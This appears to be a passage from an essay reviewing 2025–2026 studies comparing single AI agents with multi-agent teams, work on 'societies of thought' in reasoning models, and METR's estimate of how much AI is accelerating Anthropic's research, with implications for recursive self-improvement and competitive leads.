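Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team. In *independent* teams, the agents worked separately and a final step joined their answers without comparing them. In *centralised* teams, a coordinator handed out the work and checked it. Members of *decentralised* teams debated in rounds. *Hybrid* teams had a coordinator, but their members could also message each other. The researchers used six kinds of task and nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They limited the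 total number of steps, so each member of a team got fewer steps than an agent working alone.

| Task | Success rate of one agent | Change with the best team | Change with the worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
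| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

The changes are relative, so +81% means the success rate rose from 34.9% to 63.1%. Across all tasks and teams, the average change was −0.3%.

Financial analysis suits a team because one agent can read the news about a merger while others study the company's filings and operations. Minecraft is a poor fit for a team. To build a wall from a stone called diorite, a single agent looked up the recipe, put six blocks in place and crafted the wall. A team split the same three-step job between three agents and spent much of its budget on messages. Division of labour therefore helps a great deal when parts of the work can be done separately, as the cultural account would predict, but it can do serious harm on other tasks.

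Independent teams did worst on five of the six tasks. They could produce several answers but had no way to tell which was good. Similarly, Fay's participants studied four paper planes but did not build better ones.

The capability of the AI model mattered more reliably than the number of agents. The coefficient for capability was 0.126 and clearly above zero, while the one for the number of agents was 0.040, which could easily be chance. However, the uncertainty ranges overlap. No team had more than four members, so we can't infer from this study what a thousand agents would do. Measures of how the agents coordinated added little to the predictions. A simple statistical model based on capability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36.0% of the variation in new cases, and the full model explained 37.3%.

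Adding agents tended to reduce performance when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. Teams may therefore lose their advantage on any given task as models improve, though better models will also make harder tasks feasible.

Limiting the number of steps didn't fully equalise the computing power. By Kim, Gu and colleagues' own count, teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens (the words and parts of words that a model reads and writes) as single agents. The teams' losses in Minecraft are more striking given this extra computation, and some of their gain in financial analysis may have come from it rather than from teamwork.

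### A stronger opponent for the team

A cheap alternative to a team is self-consistency, which means asking one model the same question several times and taking its most common answer. *PACE* (2026) pools earlier comparisons that matched or audited costs. In one set of 107, teams beat a single straightforward attempt 42% of the time but self-consistency only 25% of the time, and they trailed self-consistency by about four percentage points on average. The comparison somewhat favours self-consistency because it uses the best self-consistency score on record. In another set, two kinds of team beat self-consistency by 1.3 and 2.7 points at a similar cost.

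*At Equal Inference Cost* (2026) compared a team with a planner, an executor and a critic to a single agent. When both made the same number of calls to the model, the team scored 1.5 points higher, a difference that chance could easily explain. In a second test, the team used two to three times as much computing power as the single agent, and both scored 73.9%.

There is a theoretical reason to expect this. If one agent reads ten documents and sends a summary to another, the second agent can't learn anything about the documents that the summary left out. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, argue from this that a single agent should make better use of a fixed number of thinking tokens, as long as it uses everything it has read. When they gave single agents and teams the same number of thinking tokens and asked questions that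 require combining several facts, single agents did as well as teams or better. They expect teams to catch up when a single agent can't use its context well, as can happen with very long texts, or when the team gets more computing power.

A single agent can also gain some of the benefits of specialisation. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) describes replacing a team of specialists with one agent that picks from a library of skills. The agent performed nearly as well as the team with far fewer tokens, but it chose badly when the library held too many similar skills. Organising the library into a hierarchy helped it choose better.

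Whether it helps to split up a task can depend on the model. *WybeCoder* (2026) tested AI systems on writing programs and proving that the programs work. Splitting the job into smaller goals helped Gemini 3, but GPT-5 and two Claude models did better working through it in sequence.

These results give little support to the idea that identical agents gain much just from working as a group. They are weaker evidence about human groups, whose members know different things. Copies of one model start with the same knowledge, so they can only tell each other what they have found since the task began. Most of these experiments also end when the task does, so they test division of labour but not the accumulation of knowledge, which matters more to Henrich's argument.

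Teams of AI agents may improve, too. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) points out that many teams consist of ordinary models with elaborate instructions. Epoch expects developers to start training agents to cooperate. If they do, today's experiments will understate what future teams can achieve.

### Finishing sooner or solving harder problems

Suppose a program has 100 separate faults and an agent needs an hour to fix each one. A hundred agents could finish in an hour instead of 100 hours, but they wouldn't fix anything that one agent couldn't.

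Now suppose each attempt at a single hard problem has a 1% chance of solving it. If 100 agents try independently, there is a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. Adding agents can therefore help with harder problems, provided that someone can recognise the right answer. But if all the agents share a blind spot, 100 attempts may be no better than one.

In October 2026, Naam reviewed experiments on large numbers of agents and concluded that using many agents mostly makes work faster. He found that on harder problems, the gains from extra agents shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. In his illustration, which uses an exponent that works like λ, doubling output takes 32 times as many researchers if the exponent is 0.2 and 1,024 times as many if it is 0.1.

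Models that predict an intelligence explosion tend to assume much higher returns. In Forethought's illustrative model, twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers. Naam also cites a 2026 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues, who assume that doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast. That corresponds to an exponent of about 1.4, which would mean that extra researchers make one another more productive.

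For comparison, he reports that OpenAI came to use 124 times as many tokens per researcher while running only 1.6 times as many experiments per researcher. Taken at face value, these figures imply that experiments scale with tokens with an exponent of about 0.1. However, experiments also need chips, and a researcher who uses more tokens may choose better experiments instead of running more.

A bigger difficulty is that most of the experiments give every agent the same problem. A company with 1,000 open research questions could give each agent a different one. Extra agents might add a lot to overall progress even if they add little on any single question, and λ could stay fairly high until the company ran out of useful questions. Naam accepts that output can rise in proportion to the number of agents when the jobs are independent, and he says the experimental evidence is thinner than he would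 like. His argument is stronger if, as he expects, self-improvement depends on a few conceptual breakthroughs, which are harder to divide among agents.

The most dramatic use of many agents so far was on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI announced in 2026 that about 10,000 agents had solved it in 88 hours, which is roughly 100 years of work for one agent. A problem that takes a century can't be solved in practice by anyone who can't wait that long, so the difference between speed and difficulty partly disappears here. But the announcement gives no indication of what 100 or 1,000 agents would have achieved with the same computing power, so we can't say how much of the success came from the number of agents and how much from the quality of the model.

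*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) measured how many tokens agents used on a more ordinary task, developing applications. Tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents, then rose as coordination took up more of their effort. This doesn't show that eight is the ideal team size, because total token use grew with every agent added and the measure doesn't cover the quality of the result.

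*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) models the choice between one agent and several mathematically. The better option depends partly on how quickly a single agent improves with more computing power. If an agent still gains a lot from thinking for longer, dividing the computing power between agents is wasteful. Once those gains level off, giving some of it to a second agent may work better.

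### Does one model contain a society?

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas argue that even a single model reasons as a community. Their evidence comes from *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026), which Evans and Agüera y Arcas co-wrote. The paper is about reasoning models, which developers train to write out their reasoning at length before answering.

The researchers gave 8,262 problems to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to four ordinary models. Another AI model then checked the reasoning for four conversational behaviours: asking and answering questions, switching viewpoint, disagreeing, and reconciling different views. DeepSeek-R1 was 35 percentage points more likely to ask and answer its own questions than the ordinary model built on the same base, and 21 points more likely to switch viewpoint. These figures are adjusted for the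 greater length of its output.

The judge model's ratings of these behaviours mostly matched a human rater's. The researchers also used the model to identify separate "voices" in the reasoning, each with its own personality and expertise. They tested this on transcripts of real debates with the names removed, and the model matched words to the right speaker 82% of the time with two speakers and 69% with four. This is a reasonable test of whether the model can tell people apart, but since real debates always have several speakers, the test doesn't show whether the model would find several voices in reasoning that has only one.

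To test whether conversation helps, the researchers altered a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1. They found a pattern of activity inside it that appears with expressions of surprise such as "Oh!", and strengthened this pattern while the model solved number puzzles. One puzzle was to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, and a solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%. Suppressing the pattern instead lowered accuracy to 23.8%.

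The surprise pattern clearly matters, but it is less clear that conversation does. Strengthening a random conversational pattern helped only about four points more than strengthening a random pattern unrelated to conversation. Strengthening the surprise pattern also made the model check its results about six more times per puzzle, but a person thinking alone may also express surprise and recheck their work.

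Finally, Kim, Lai and colleagues trained a small model on the puzzles and rewarded it only for correct answers in the right format. Its accuracy rose from almost nothing to about 58%. It also questioned and disagreed with itself more, although this was not rewarded. It changed viewpoint more often at first, then less often as it learned to find the answer with fewer changes. Models that had first practised on dialogues learned faster than models that had practised on monologues, reaching 38% accuracy early in training compared with 28%. A model with no such practice eventually caught up with the one trained on dialogues.

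Kim, Lai and colleagues decline to say whether the reasoning is a discussion within a simulated group or a single mind simulating a discussion. Evans and colleagues go further and conclude that robust reasoning is social "even when it occurs within a single mind".

That conclusion uses the word "social" too loosely. All the voices belong to one model with one memory and one reward, and none has information the others lack. This looks more like one optimised system whose reasoning resembles a conversation. That style may come from human culture, since the model learned from human writing, which is full of arguments. If one model can get the benefits of debate by itself, there is less reason to run several, which fits Tran and Kiela's finding that a single agent usually does at least as well as a team with the same budget.

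### How much AI speeds up AI research

AI companies' own research is closer to recursive self-improvement than any of these tests, but most of the figures come from the companies themselves. By Anthropic's ratings, its AI model Claude led under 1% of the company's research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. According to Naam, Claude led or collaborated on more than 90% of tasks but completed none autonomously.

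Anthropic's developers also produced eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as they did before they had coding agents. The company itself called this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", as The Decoder reported. METR worked out in July what the figure might mean for researchers who used to spend half their time coding. With a standard economic formula:

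gain in productivity = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

If AI mostly speeds up the less important code, METR's estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. Even that range could be too high if AI writes longer programs to do the same job.

Staff surveys give higher numbers, but people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a controlled experiment in early 2025, METR found that AI made experienced software developers take 19% longer to complete their tasks. When METR later tested some of the same developers, AI seemed to save them 18% of their time and newly recruited developers 4%. Both later results are compatible with no effect. METR warns that the true gain could be much larger for the developers and tasks missing from the experiment.

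Gains in speed can also overstate gains in value. The technical workers in METR's May 2026 survey typically reported working three times as fast, but put their gain in value at 1.4-fold to twofold. The same month, METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the company's staff survey gave little evidence about the level of risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse.

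METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research, with access to interviews and data on unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes the report, which METR published on 5 November 2026. METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's own index of AI capability had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had given lower estimates when it released recent models, including 1.7 for Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes unreleased models.

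METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI caused about 80% of it. If so, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before, and AI multiplied that pace by about 1.6. In informal polls, staff using the best internal model said it made them around 12 times as productive. Both estimates could be true only if most of the time staff saved did little to speed up the company as a whole.

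This is the best available evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research, but it has serious limits. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thinks the true acceleration could be from 1.3 to 3 times. The index favours tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real progress. Growth may also have been unusually slow in the earlier period, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders must rely heavily on METR's judgement.

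The report weakens one of Naam's arguments from September, that AI progress showed no sign of speeding up. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says a naive extrapolation would put fully automated self-improvement less than a year away. METR saw no major obstacle to continued progress over the next 12 months but had little confidence in that conclusion.

But Ord's warning still applies, since a loop can accelerate for a while and then stall. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises an argument by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas that progress has accelerated while each further gain has become more expensive. If they are right, a doubled pace could come from higher spending and a better tool, even if the gains are too small to keep the loop going. By contrast, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI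 research resembles the kind of mathematics AI is already good at, where persistence turns up many easy discoveries that people have missed.

These figures don't clearly support either account of human history. Researchers at Anthropic use AI mainly as an assistant, so most of the acceleration comes from people and AI working together, which is close to what Evans and his co-authors expect. But those assistants are also far more capable than they were a year earlier, and the published figures don't separate the effect of better models from that of running more of them.

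### Is one developer pulling ahead?

If improvement were local, we would expect one developer to pull further and further ahead of the rest. We could check this by comparing released models, for example by measuring how many months freely downloadable models lag behind the best commercial ones, or how often a new company takes the lead.

These comparisons leave out models that companies haven't released. METR learned of three Anthropic models that had finished training between July and October 2026 but weren't available to the public. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump, when Anthropic introduced Mythos, and otherwise no change in the pace of progress. A rival that matched Anthropic's best public model might still be well behind Anthropic's best internal one.

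A lead of a given length also represents more progress when the leader moves faster. At 1.9 times the old pace, a six-month lead represents as much progress as an 11-month lead did before.

On the other hand, frontier abilities quickly become cheap. Genewein and colleagues cite one estimate that the price of reaching a given test score has fallen five- to tenfold a year since 2023, and another that it has fallen 13-fold a year. They expect many suppliers to offer the same abilities, so that customers can easily switch. The falling prices are strong evidence that older abilities spread, but a leader could still be pulling away at the frontier. In a contest such as defending computers against attack, last year's abilities may not be enough.

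Rival AI developers also seem to reach some of the same discoveries at about the same time. Genewein and colleagues list candidate disproofs of the exponential time hypothesis from both Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI. The hypothesis is a well-known conjecture about how hard certain computing problems are. If both disproofs were independent and turned out to be correct, they would resemble the simultaneous inventions that Henrich and Muthukrishna emphasise.

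Anthropic's reason for censoring METR's report bears on the old argument about whether innovations leak. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing what drives the speed-up could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. He evidently believes that rivals could use Anthropic's discoveries, which fits Hanson's view that innovations transfer between projects. But he also thinks secrecy can slow the spread. A local lead of the kind Yudkowsky describes would need that secrecy to last for at least a few rounds of improvement.
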